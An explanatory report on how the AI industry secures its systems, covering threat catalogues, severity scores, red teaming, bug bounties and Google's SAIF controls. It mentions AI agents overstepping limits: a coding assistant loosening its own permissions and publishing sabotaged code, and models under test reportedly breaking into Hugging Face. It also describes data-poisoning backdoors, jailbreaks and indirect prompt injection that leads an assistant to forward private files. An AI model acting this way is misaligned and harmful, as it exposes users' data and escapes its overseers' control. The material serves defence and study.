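# How the AI industry secures its systems: risk frameworks, red teaming and vulnerability reward programmes

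## What can be attacked in an AI system, and how companies look for weaknesses

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on machine-learning models and the software around them. Attacks can do more harm when the software has more abilities. A chatbot that only writes text can embarrass its owner, but an AI agent, in which a model also takes actions through tools such as an email account, can give away its user's private files. Companies that build or deploy AI systems look for weaknesses in four main ways: they use published frameworks of threats and safeguards, carry out red teaming (attacking a system with permission, as an adversary would), pay outsiders who report flaws, and cooperate with one another.

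A simple agent might be an assistant that can read a user's email and files and send messages. Suppose the user asks it to summarise new mail, and a message from a stranger contains an instruction to collect private files and forward them to an outside address, written in type too faint for the user to notice. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the files without guessing a password or breaking into a computer, even though the user only asked for a summary.

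### The parts of a system, and an attack on each

Google's security framework divides an AI system into data, model, application and infrastructure, as Curry and Beanish describe in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. For the email assistant, the data are mainly the texts from which the model learned. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that turn one text into another. The application is everything that makes the model useful to this user, including the developer's standing instructions, the connection to the mailbox and the tool that sends messages. The infrastructure is the machines and storage, owned by some company, on which all of this runs.

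Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wishes. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in every size of model they tested. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an impractical amount for a large model. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. The backdoor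 was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked even in the largest models, which were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and for which the poison made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm, so the result leaves open whether 250 documents could plant a more harmful backdoor. The same researchers did plant one during fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It made the model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. But an attacker would first need access to the fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that how practical this is has been less well studied. They also found that further training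 on clean text gradually weakened another of their backdoors. The experiments undermine the idea that a model's size protects it from poisoning, but they do not show that an outsider could get poisoned documents past a commercial developer's filters.

The characteristic attack on the model itself is the jailbreak, in which a user finds an input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might coax the email assistant into writing a fraudulent letter from a bank. A jailbreak is universal if the same method works across many forbidden requests. Jailbreaks fit poorly into the traditional categories of computer attack, because nobody's data leaks and nothing stops working. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore lists "misuse enablement" as a separate goal of attackers, alongside the older goals of disrupting a system, corrupting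 its output and breaching privacy.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits inside material the model reads, such as a web page or a stranger's email, so the attacker needs no account on the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. The possible damage depends on the application. A model without tools can at worst mislead its reader, but if it has tools, David C advises considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

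Weight theft is an attack on the infrastructure. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement or monitoring. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the incentive to steal weights increases as models become more powerful and more costly to develop. A thief may also want to inspect the weights to prepare stronger attacks on the model. An attacker without access to the files can instead attempt model extraction, which involves sending the model many queries and inferring its properties from the answers. According to NIST, this cannot produce an exact copy, but it may produce a model that performs about as well at the same task.

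The division into four layers is useful mainly for deciding who is responsible for what, since in most companies different teams look after different layers. But an attack can cross from one layer to another. The stranger's email, for example, enters through the application and succeeds because of a property of the model. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), writing for the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, use the same four layers and raise the same problem, that attacks cross layers managed by separate teams.

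### Two incidents of 2025

The email attack closely resembles a real flaw. In 2025 the security company Radware found that it could extract data from a user's Gmail account through Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches many sources and writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the attacker sent a legitimate-looking email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user later asked the agent to summarise the day's mail or research the inbox, the agent read the email and followed the hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so even an employer with good defences had almost no chance of detecting the leak.

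Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The evidence is a demonstration by researchers, and OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes harm that could have followed.

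In the other incident, attackers stole data from many organisations without deceiving a model. In August 2025 they broke into Drift, an AI chatbot platform, and stole the digital keys that connected it to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service in which companies keep their sales and support records. According to Srinivasan and Rao, the attackers queried the records of more than 700 organisations over ten days, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and searched the copied data for passwords left in support tickets. Each request travelled over a trusted connection and looked like normal Drift activity.

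AI systems are software, so they share old software problems such as stolen keys. This theft was so large because of the access customers had given a chatbot. The keys never expired and had no limit on their scope, and security teams monitored human users closely but not the chatbot.

### Why ordinary software security does not carry over unchanged

In conventional software, a vulnerability is typically a mistake in the code. Someone finds it, a programmer corrects it, and a test confirms that the attack no longer works. SQL injection is the standard example. For nearly thirty years, attackers have typed database commands into the fields of web pages, and badly written sites have passed them to the database to run. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can never read the input as a command.

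A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. NIST and David C agree on this, but NIST compares the problem to SQL injection, and David C thinks that comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a similar cure. He argues that there may never be one. Developers can train a model to give its instructions priority over anything in the data, mark off the untrusted text, or try to detect injections. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, but none separates instructions from data. Filtering for suspicious phrases is the least effective, since an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

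David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks it sensible to limit what it may do. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The email assistant would then be unable to open private files or send messages while it reads the stranger's message. This is safe, but it removes much of the reason for having an assistant.

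Srinivasan and Rao describe two more assumptions that no longer hold. Engineers used to assume that a file did nothing until somebody ran it, but some common model formats execute code as soon as a user loads the file. They also assumed that administrators granted privileges on purpose, but an agent tends to inherit whatever access its user has, which is often access to everything.

Chance also affects whether an attack works. A model usually draws each next token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same malicious email may work today and fail tomorrow. When OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for safety flaws, it required attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding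 at least once. The threshold is a reasonable way to keep reports checkable, but it is a poor guide to danger. For the same reason, a tester learns very little from seeing an attack fail once.

Weaknesses in AI systems are also hard to repair. Srinivasan and Rao describe a flaw in Kilo Code, an AI coding assistant, in which instructions in an ordinary text file led the assistant to loosen its own permissions and then publish sabotaged code. The tool had worked as designed, so there was no faulty line of code to fix. A company can still close a particular route of attack, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, but the model remains just as likely to mistake data for instructions. To change that, the developer must retrain the model, which can make the mistake less likely but not rule it out.

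### Security flaws, harmful content and misbehaviour

Companies treat only some of the problems with a model as security problems. A security vulnerability lets an attacker reach data or actions that should be off limits, as when a stranger obtains a user's files. Harmful content is output that the developer does not want the model to produce for anyone, such as a fraudulent bank letter. A user who asks for such a letter and gets it has not broken into anything. Researchers use the word misalignment for misbehaviour without an attacker, as when an assistant asked to tidy an inbox forwards confidential files to a colleague because that seemed helpful. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the German broadcaster DW reported.

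Google's reward programme covers attacks that leak sensitive information, alter a victim's account or extract a model's parameters, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants jailbreaks and alignment issues reported through the feedback function inside each product, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports, and they earn nothing from the programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that Google does this because the feedback function records the model version and the context of the conversation, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem, and because fixing bad content requires long-term training across the whole model.

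The second reason would also exclude prompt injection, which has no quick fix either, yet Google pays for prompt injection attacks that leak a user's data. In practice, rewards seem to depend on whether an attack harms someone other than the person typing.

OpenAI divides reports differently, between a security programme and, since March 2026, a safety programme. The safety programme covers the stranger's email. It also covers some harmful actions by an agent, even without an attacker, if the report shows plausible and material harm. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally invites selected researchers to look for them in a particular field, such as biological risk. Companies sort reports by the result rather than the technique, so they may treat an injected instruction that steals a file differently from one that only produces an offensive summary.

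### Four ways of looking for weaknesses

A framework collects existing knowledge about attacks and defences. It may be a threat catalogue, which names and classifies known attacks, or a list of controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. Google's framework has elements of both. Curry and Beanish explain that it identifies 15 risks, indicates where in a system each one arises and links each to controls. For example, the designer of an email assistant would find controls for checking inputs and restricting an agent's permissions.

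Red teaming tests whether the controls work. Testers put a message like the stranger's into a trial mailbox and count how often the files are sent out. People can do this by hand, or software can do it at a much larger scale. In the automated version NIST describes, one model writes the attacks, the target responds, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded.

A vulnerability reward programme, or bug bounty, is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security weaknesses. Outsiders may try things that the company's own staff would not think of. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI-related issues, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn.

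Companies also pool what they learn. The Coalition for Secure AI, which began in July 2024, has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has given it the data behind its own map of risks. Competitors have good reason to cooperate because their products tend to fail in the same way. Srinivasan and Rao report that researchers who examined AI coding tools found 30 vulnerabilities, and that every major product they tested had some.

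## Catalogues of attacks and scores for severity

Developers can use a threat catalogue to check which attacks could affect their own system. Catalogues differ in what counts as an entry. MITRE lists the steps an attacker takes, OWASP lists risks to an application, and NIST sorts attacks by their properties, so an attack sent in a stranger's email appears differently in each.

### The same attack in three catalogues

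MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled its ATLAS catalogue on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques, and mitigations list possible defences. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that two of the tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. One is gaining access to the model, which can mean anything from sending it queries to holding its weights. The other is preparing the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

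ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and the training body EC-Council gives 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques therefore grew by about half in eight months. But some of that growth must come from easier contribution, since MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a new process for outside submissions and a move to monthly releases.

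ATLAS divides the email attack into steps, each with its own entry. The attacker disguises the instructions in faint type, gets the model to follow them through indirect prompt injection, and uses the assistant's own mail tool to send the files out. Separate entries help a defender see where the attack could be stopped. For example, a rule against sending files to unknown addresses would prevent the theft even after the injection had succeeded. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends the catalogue for this sort of exercise because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or merely tick boxes. ATLAS has no technique for the decision to let the assistant read every file, because no attacker made that decision. It addresses the decision only indirectly, in mitigations that advise tighter permissions.

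The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, puts that decision near the top of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the third version of which it released in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, up from sixth in the 2025 list. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than the job requires. The other seven are, in order, the supply chain, poisoning of data and models, unbounded consumption (running up huge computing costs), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the developer's standing instructions, weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve text, and careless handling of a model's output.

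The top three all apply to the email attack. The list shows the designer two separate mistakes, trusting the text of an email and granting too much access, along with the resulting harm. It does not give the order of events, so planning a test from the list alone would be hard.

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the older list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the newer one covers a model that acts, with tools and memory. An email assistant is both, so its designers need both lists. The attack falls mainly under the first entry on the agents' list, the hijacking of an agent's goal.

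NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies attacks without ranking them or arranging them in a chain of steps. The March 2025 edition separates generative systems from those that only predict or classify, then sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. The stranger's email attack takes place after deployment, aims to breach privacy, and requires only the ability to alter something the model will read, not knowledge of its weights. A researcher can use these properties to work out which defences could help. Keeping the model's design secret, for example, would do little here. But the classification is the same whether the assistant can open one folder or all the company's files.

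Companies therefore often need to translate between catalogues. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps the list's ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents. The appendix specifies a version of each framework so that later changes do not break the links.

### How much the rankings owe to opinion

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its list by practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, its co-chair Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs. Automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. Practitioners' votes still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders justified this weighting by saying that the list is a consensus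 product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn what hundreds of practitioners believe.

The vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked similarly in both.

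OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if practitioners had overrated the risk. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's own view that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Victims may fail to notice injections, as Radware warned employers would with ShadowLeak, or a classifier may record an injection that caused a data leak as disclosure instead. The high count for misinformation partly reflects OWASP's choice of database, since a database of AI harms will contain many confident wrong answers, which need no attacker.

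Expert judgement can also be inconsistent. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, includes its own list of ten core risks, ranked by "expert-assessed severity". Misuse of tools comes first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes tenth. Yet goal hijacking is first in OWASP's Top 10 for agents, and prompt injection is first in its list for language model applications. The three lists do not directly contradict one another, because their definitions overlap (AIVSS counts hidden prompts in a tool's description as tool misuse). But a company that set its budget by rank would spend it differently depending on which list it used.

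The objection applies less to the other two catalogues, which do not rank their entries. NIST drew its taxonomy from the research literature. MITRE grades the evidence for each technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it. Readers can use these grades to filter out speculative entries, but the grades do not measure how often an attack happens. The objection is largely correct for the OWASP lists. They are good checklists, and their order is best read as a measure of what worries practitioners.

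### How CVSS scores a flaw

Catalogues describe kinds of attack, but a company that receives a report of a particular flaw also needs to know how urgent that flaw is. For ordinary software, it usually uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit association of incident response teams, owns the system, and the latest version is 4.0.

An assessor produces the base score by answering eleven multiple-choice questions. Five concern the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user must do something. The other six concern harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, three for the vulnerable system and three for other systems the attacker can reach through it. The resulting score can be up to 10, with 4.0 or more rated Medium,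 7.0 or more High, and 9.0 or more Critical. Organisations can adjust the score for known exploits and their own circumstances, but vendors usually publish only the base score.

A prompt injection flaw can go through this process, as EchoLeak did. Researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails and documents. It worked much like ShadowLeak. Once the attacker's email had arrived, an ordinary work question from the employee could lead Copilot to leak internal data, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. It also listed EchoLeak in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and gave it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3 (Critical).

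*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS remains the right tool for many security findings in AI products, which is clearly true for something like a stolen key. Prompt injection is harder to score. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often involve probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify. In CVSS 4.0, the metric for special attack conditions has only two values, and one of them covers any attack that may need several attempts. An injection that works every second time and one that works once in a thousand could therefore get the same value.

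Permissions cause a second difficulty, because the harm from an injected instruction depends on what the agent can reach, which varies between customers. A base score of 9.3 stays the same whether a firm's assistant can access one mailbox or everything. CVSS lets customers adjust the score, but they must first know what the agent can reach, and few organisations monitored Drift's chatbot closely enough to know that.

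### AIVSS, a score for agents

AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, takes the CVSS base score and adds an amount for the agent's abilities. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security company Spektion describes that version as still current in mid-2026. OWASP explains the added amount using the example of a database flaw with a score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

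The assessor rates ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The calculation then has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. Suppose the injection flaw in the email assistant has a CVSS base score of 7.0. The ratings might be as follows.

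| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It sends messages without asking the user |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read files and send mail, but do little else |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Ordinary sentences determine which tools it uses |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts only on what is in the mailbox and files |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same email can lead to different actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not its reasons |
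| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 0.0 | It always acts as the same user |
| Other agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools |

The ratings add up to 5.0. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455. With no safeguards, the total is 8.455, which rounds to 8.5, a severity rating of High.

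A stricter assessor could reasonably rate tools, context, opacity and persistence at 1.0 each. The sum would be 7.0 and the score 9.0, which is Critical. OWASP advises users to compare bands and ignore differences within a band, but these two defensible sets of ratings fall in different bands.

The score depends far more on how the assessor labels a safeguard than on how the safeguard changes the agent. Suppose the developer makes the assistant ask the user before it sends anything, which would stop most thefts of this kind. Autonomy falls to 0, but the score falls only from 8.5 to 8.2. If the assessor also counts the approval step as a strong mitigation, the score drops to 5.5, or Medium. Because the 0.67 multiplier applies to the whole sum, no flaw behind strong safeguards can score above 6.7, and the result can fall below the CVSS base that OWASP calls the floor. OWASP describes the 0.67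 as provisional, agreed by consensus among the designers, and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

The AIVSS formula also contains no success rate, although OWASP says that assessors need to think about probability when scoring agents. Unpredictable behaviour adds the same amount to the score, about 0.3 in this example, whether the attack works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

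The advice that comes with AIVSS scores may be more useful than the scores themselves. OWASP describes a flaw that scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. Most of the danger comes from the agent's abilities, so OWASP recommends restricting its tools, memory or independence before working on the flaw itself. That order is right for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to patch. Developers can also use the list of factors to see which restrictions to consider, whatever the exact score.

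### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft takes a simpler approach that uses no formula. Microsoft (2023) extended its existing severity guide to AI so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in the same terms. As of November 2024, the resulting table rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim must do anything. An attack that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions in that user's name, is Critical if it needs no interaction and Important if it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately.

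The email attack would therefore be Critical if asking for a summary does not count as interaction. It should not count, since the user would have asked anyway and has no chance to notice the danger. In the same table, poisoning is Critical if the model's decisions or output reach other users, but Low if they reach only the attacker. Stealing a confidential model is also Critical.

The table is quicker to apply than AIVSS and leaves less room for adjustment. It still does not include a success rate, although Microsoft says that it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Microsoft treats extracting the developer's standing instructions from a model as out of scope, while OWASP ranks their exposure eighth and, according to Invicti, rates individual cases anywhere from informational to critical. The two positions are fairly close, because OWASP tells developers to assume that users can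 discover these instructions, and a developer who has followed that advice and kept passwords out of them loses little when someone does.

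## Frameworks of security controls

A framework of security controls links risks to protective measures, and some frameworks also name the party that should carry out each measure. Threat catalogues describe attacks, and severity scores help a company decide which flaw to fix first, but neither assigns tasks to anyone. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a convenient example because Google publishes its links between risks and measures in full, so a reader can trace a risk from its cause to its remedies.

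### The six elements of 2023

Google first presented SAIF in 2023 as six broad aims, which it calls core elements. For the company behind the email assistant, they might mean the following.

1. Expand strong security foundations to AI. The assistant's keys to the mailbox should expire and have a limited scope, like any other well-managed keys.
2. Extend detection and response. The staff who watch for intruders on the network should watch the assistant's activity too.
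3. Automate defences. Software has to screen the incoming mail, because attackers can send it faster than people can read it.
4. Harmonise controls across platforms. A company with three assistants should not have three different rules about sending files.
5. Adapt controls through faster feedback. When a test or an incident exposes a weakness, the company should use the result to improve its defences or, as SecurityWeek adds, the model itself.
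6. Put AI risks in the context of the business. The same model is more dangerous in the payroll office than in a team that writes birthday greetings. SecurityWeek explains that a company needs a complete inventory of its models for this, and an assessment of each one's use, data and outside suppliers.

Most of this is what a good security team already does for other software, so the elements are easy to accept, but they are too general to check. Google's guide to applying them also shows how much the risks have since changed. The first step in the guide is to understand the intended use, and Google suggests that a model that summarises an analyst's report may raise fewer complex issues than one that predicts credit risk. This is reasonable if the model reads one report and writes one summary. But the ShadowLeak attack also began with a request for a summary, and it was dangerous because the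 agent could reach both a mailbox and the outside world. Assessing a system's risk therefore requires knowing what it can reach as well as its purpose.

### From a risk to a responsible party

The SAIF risk map is far more specific and covers the four parts of an AI system described earlier. According to Google's *SAIF Map*, the lower half of the diagram shows how a developer makes a model, and the upper half shows how the model reaches users through an application. Google calls companies that train or fine-tune models "model creators" and companies that build products on them "model consumers". A company can be both, as Google is.

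For each of the 15 risks, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks the components where someone could introduce the risk and those where someone could recognise or encounter it. These components can be far apart. For example, a poisoned training document can take effect only in the finished model.

Google's *Risks* also lists who is responsible for addressing each risk and which controls they should use. The model creator is responsible for addressing data poisoning and should clean the training data, keep an inventory of data and models, restrict internal access to them, protect them from alteration and use secure development tools. The model consumer is responsible for addressing denial of service, in which an attacker overloads the system with resource-intensive requests. The only control listed for this risk is managing access to the application.

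Google's *Controls* arranges the same material the other way round, as 24 controls in six groups. Only three are for model creators alone, and all concern the data used to train or evaluate models. The five application controls are for model consumers alone. The four infrastructure controls apply to a model consumer only if it stores models itself. A company that builds an email assistant on a rented model therefore has 17 of the 24 controls to consider.

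This division of labour is the most useful part of the map, because a company that buys access to a model may assume that the model's developer has dealt with prompt injection. Google makes both parties responsible for prompt injection, but it makes only the model consumer responsible for "rogue actions", its term for unintended actions by an agent, whether caused by an error or an attack. The developer can make the model less likely to obey the stranger's email, but the company that connected the model to a mailbox has to limit what happens if the model does obey.

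Google's two lists do not fully agree, however. The list of risks gives three controls for disclosure of sensitive data: privacy-enhancing technologies, careful management of user data, and checks on the model's output. The list of controls also matches this risk with restricted permissions for agents, user approval and logging. A designer who consulted only the list of risks would miss the measures most likely to prevent the theft.

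The entry for prompt injection has a related weakness. Its controls are filtering the input, checking the output, and training and testing the model against attacks, while restricted permissions are listed under rogue actions instead. Google notes in the text that an injection can do much more harm when the two risks occur together, but a designer working from the lists of controls has to infer the connection.

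### What became of the map

In September 2025 Google gave the data behind the map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The Coalition released it as the CoSAI Risk Map, one of its open-source tools, and said it would keep developing it, according to *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) from OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts the Coalition.

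The Coalition has since replaced the map's two original roles, set by Google, with seven, including model provider and application developer, according to a mirrored copy of CoSAI's introductory file for the project. This suits the current market better, since different companies may train a model, host it and build a product on it. The Coalition also retired the self-assessment questionnaire. Its replacement shows people the risks and controls for their role but doesn't give them a score.

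The data are now in machine-readable files, so a company can load them into its compliance software. Automated checks compare the links between risks and controls in both directions, and should catch mismatches like those in Google's lists. The conversion seems incomplete, since part of the same introductory file still refers to model creators and model consumers. But work on the map continues. CoSAI (2026) lists a special interest group for the map in its risk governance workstream, in a review of its second year.

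### The version for agents

Google extended SAIF to agents in October 2025 as SAIF 2.0. Kotsovinos and Flynn set out three principles for it: an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be carefully limited, and its actions and planning must be observable. Each principle has a corresponding control. Users must approve any action that changes their data or that the agent takes on their behalf. The agent's permissions must follow least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Logs must record the agent's actions, its use of tools and its reasoning.

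Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four parts, and the stranger's email can pass through all of them.

The application and its perception component collect what the user typed, along with context such as recently opened documents. At this stage the agent has to distinguish the user's commands from text written by others. The reasoning core, which consists of one or more models, then makes a plan and revises it as new information arrives. An injected instruction can change the plan during these revisions. Orchestration connects the reasoning core to tools, memory, reference material and sometimes other models. If an injected instruction reaches the memory, it can affect later sessions as well. Finally, response rendering turns the output into what the user sees. This step can also leak data, because an image link in a summary may send private information to an outside server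 when the application loads the image.

Google considers it critical to separate an agent's standing instructions "unambiguously" from user data and other inputs, often with special tokens. David C's objection to marking off untrusted text also applies to these tokens, so designers should assume that the separation will sometimes fail and build the rest of the agent accordingly.

The agent map focuses on disclosure of sensitive data and rogue actions, two of the 15 risks. Some of Google's examples involve no attacker, as when an agent emails the wrong "Mike". In others, the attack has a delayed effect. For example, an attacker might hide a rule in a calendar invitation that makes the agent open the front door whenever the user later says an unrelated word. A tester who checked only whether an agent immediately obeyed a malicious message would miss this attack, and a user who saw the door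 open would have little reason to suspect the invitation.

### The email assistant under SAIF

Google recommends combining deterministic controls with reasoning-based defences to protect agents. Deterministic controls are fixed rules in ordinary software, which give the same result every time. Reasoning-based defences depend on a model's judgement, for example about whether an email looks like an attack. In the running example, the controls that could stop the theft outright are mostly deterministic, while those that could only make it less likely mostly depend on a model's judgement.

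| SAIF control | What it could mean for the assistant | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | A filter looks for hidden or suspicious instructions in new mail | Lowers the odds |
| Adversarial training and testing | The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in mail | Lowers the odds |
| Output validation | Ordinary software blocks files addressed to anyone outside an approved list | Stops theft by email, but not by other routes |
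| Agent permissions | The assistant can read new mail during a summary, but cannot open files, send anything or contact outside servers | Stops it |
| Agent user control | The assistant asks the user before it sends anything | Lowers the odds, depending on the user's attention |
| Agent observability | Logs record which files the assistant opened and where it sent them | Does not stop it, but helps the company notice and respond |

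Permissions are the strongest of these controls. An agent that summarises new mail needs access only to that mail. Google suggests enforcing such limits with a reference monitor, software that checks each of the agent's requests against a rule. An email from a stranger may still mislead the model and distort the summary, but if the model tries to open a private file, the monitor blocks the request.

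This works only if the monitor sets the permissions before the model opens the mail. Google wants an agent's privileges to adapt to the user's request and to trusted information about the context. The information must be trusted because, if the model chose its own permissions after reading the stranger's message, the attacker could influence the choice and the control would again depend on chance.

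However, users want more than summaries. Suppose a user asks the assistant to reply to everyone who has requested a contract and attach a copy. The assistant must then read strangers' messages, open a file and send it outside the company. A fixed rule can still limit the assistant to that one file, which prevents the theft of all the others. But it is hard to write a rule that identifies which strangers should receive the contract.

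For requests like this, the company must rely on user approval. Software can ensure that nothing is sent until the user clicks to approve it, but it cannot make the user read the message first, and people who approve many routine messages tend to stop reading them. Approval also doesn't cover everything. Users might not think of loading an image in a summary as an action on their behalf, although it can leak data just as an email can. An AIVSS assessor should therefore hesitate before calling an approval step a strong, validated mitigation, the label that lowered the rating of the example in the previous section from High to Medium.

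Google Cloud advises developers to consider whether an agent should use its own identity or the user's when it connects to other systems. An assistant that acts as the user can open whatever the user can. With its own identity, it could have access to fewer files, and the logs would show which actions were the assistant's. But a separate identity makes the assistant safer only if the company also limits what it can access. A single identity that serves a whole company might need access to every mailbox, and one successful prompt injection could then expose many people's mail.

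Several of the remaining controls do little against this attack. Application access management keeps out unauthorised users, but the attacker never logs in. Cleaning the training data doesn't help because the email arrives after training. Google applies its assurance controls, including red teaming and incident response, and most of its governance controls to every risk. One governance control, risk governance, requires a company to record and monitor the risk that remains. That record should include the share of malicious emails that the filter misses.

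### Frameworks from standards bodies

Google offers companies a self-assessment based on SAIF. It can help them plan, but it gives their customers no independent assurance. Standards bodies publish frameworks with wider backing, although these differ greatly in how specific and how close to completion they are.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023, is the broadest. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers security alongside other qualities such as fairness, privacy and safety. A company that applied it to the email assistant would work out who a leak could harm, test how likely a leak was, and decide what to do about it. The company would still have to come up with the rule against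 the assistant sending files by itself.

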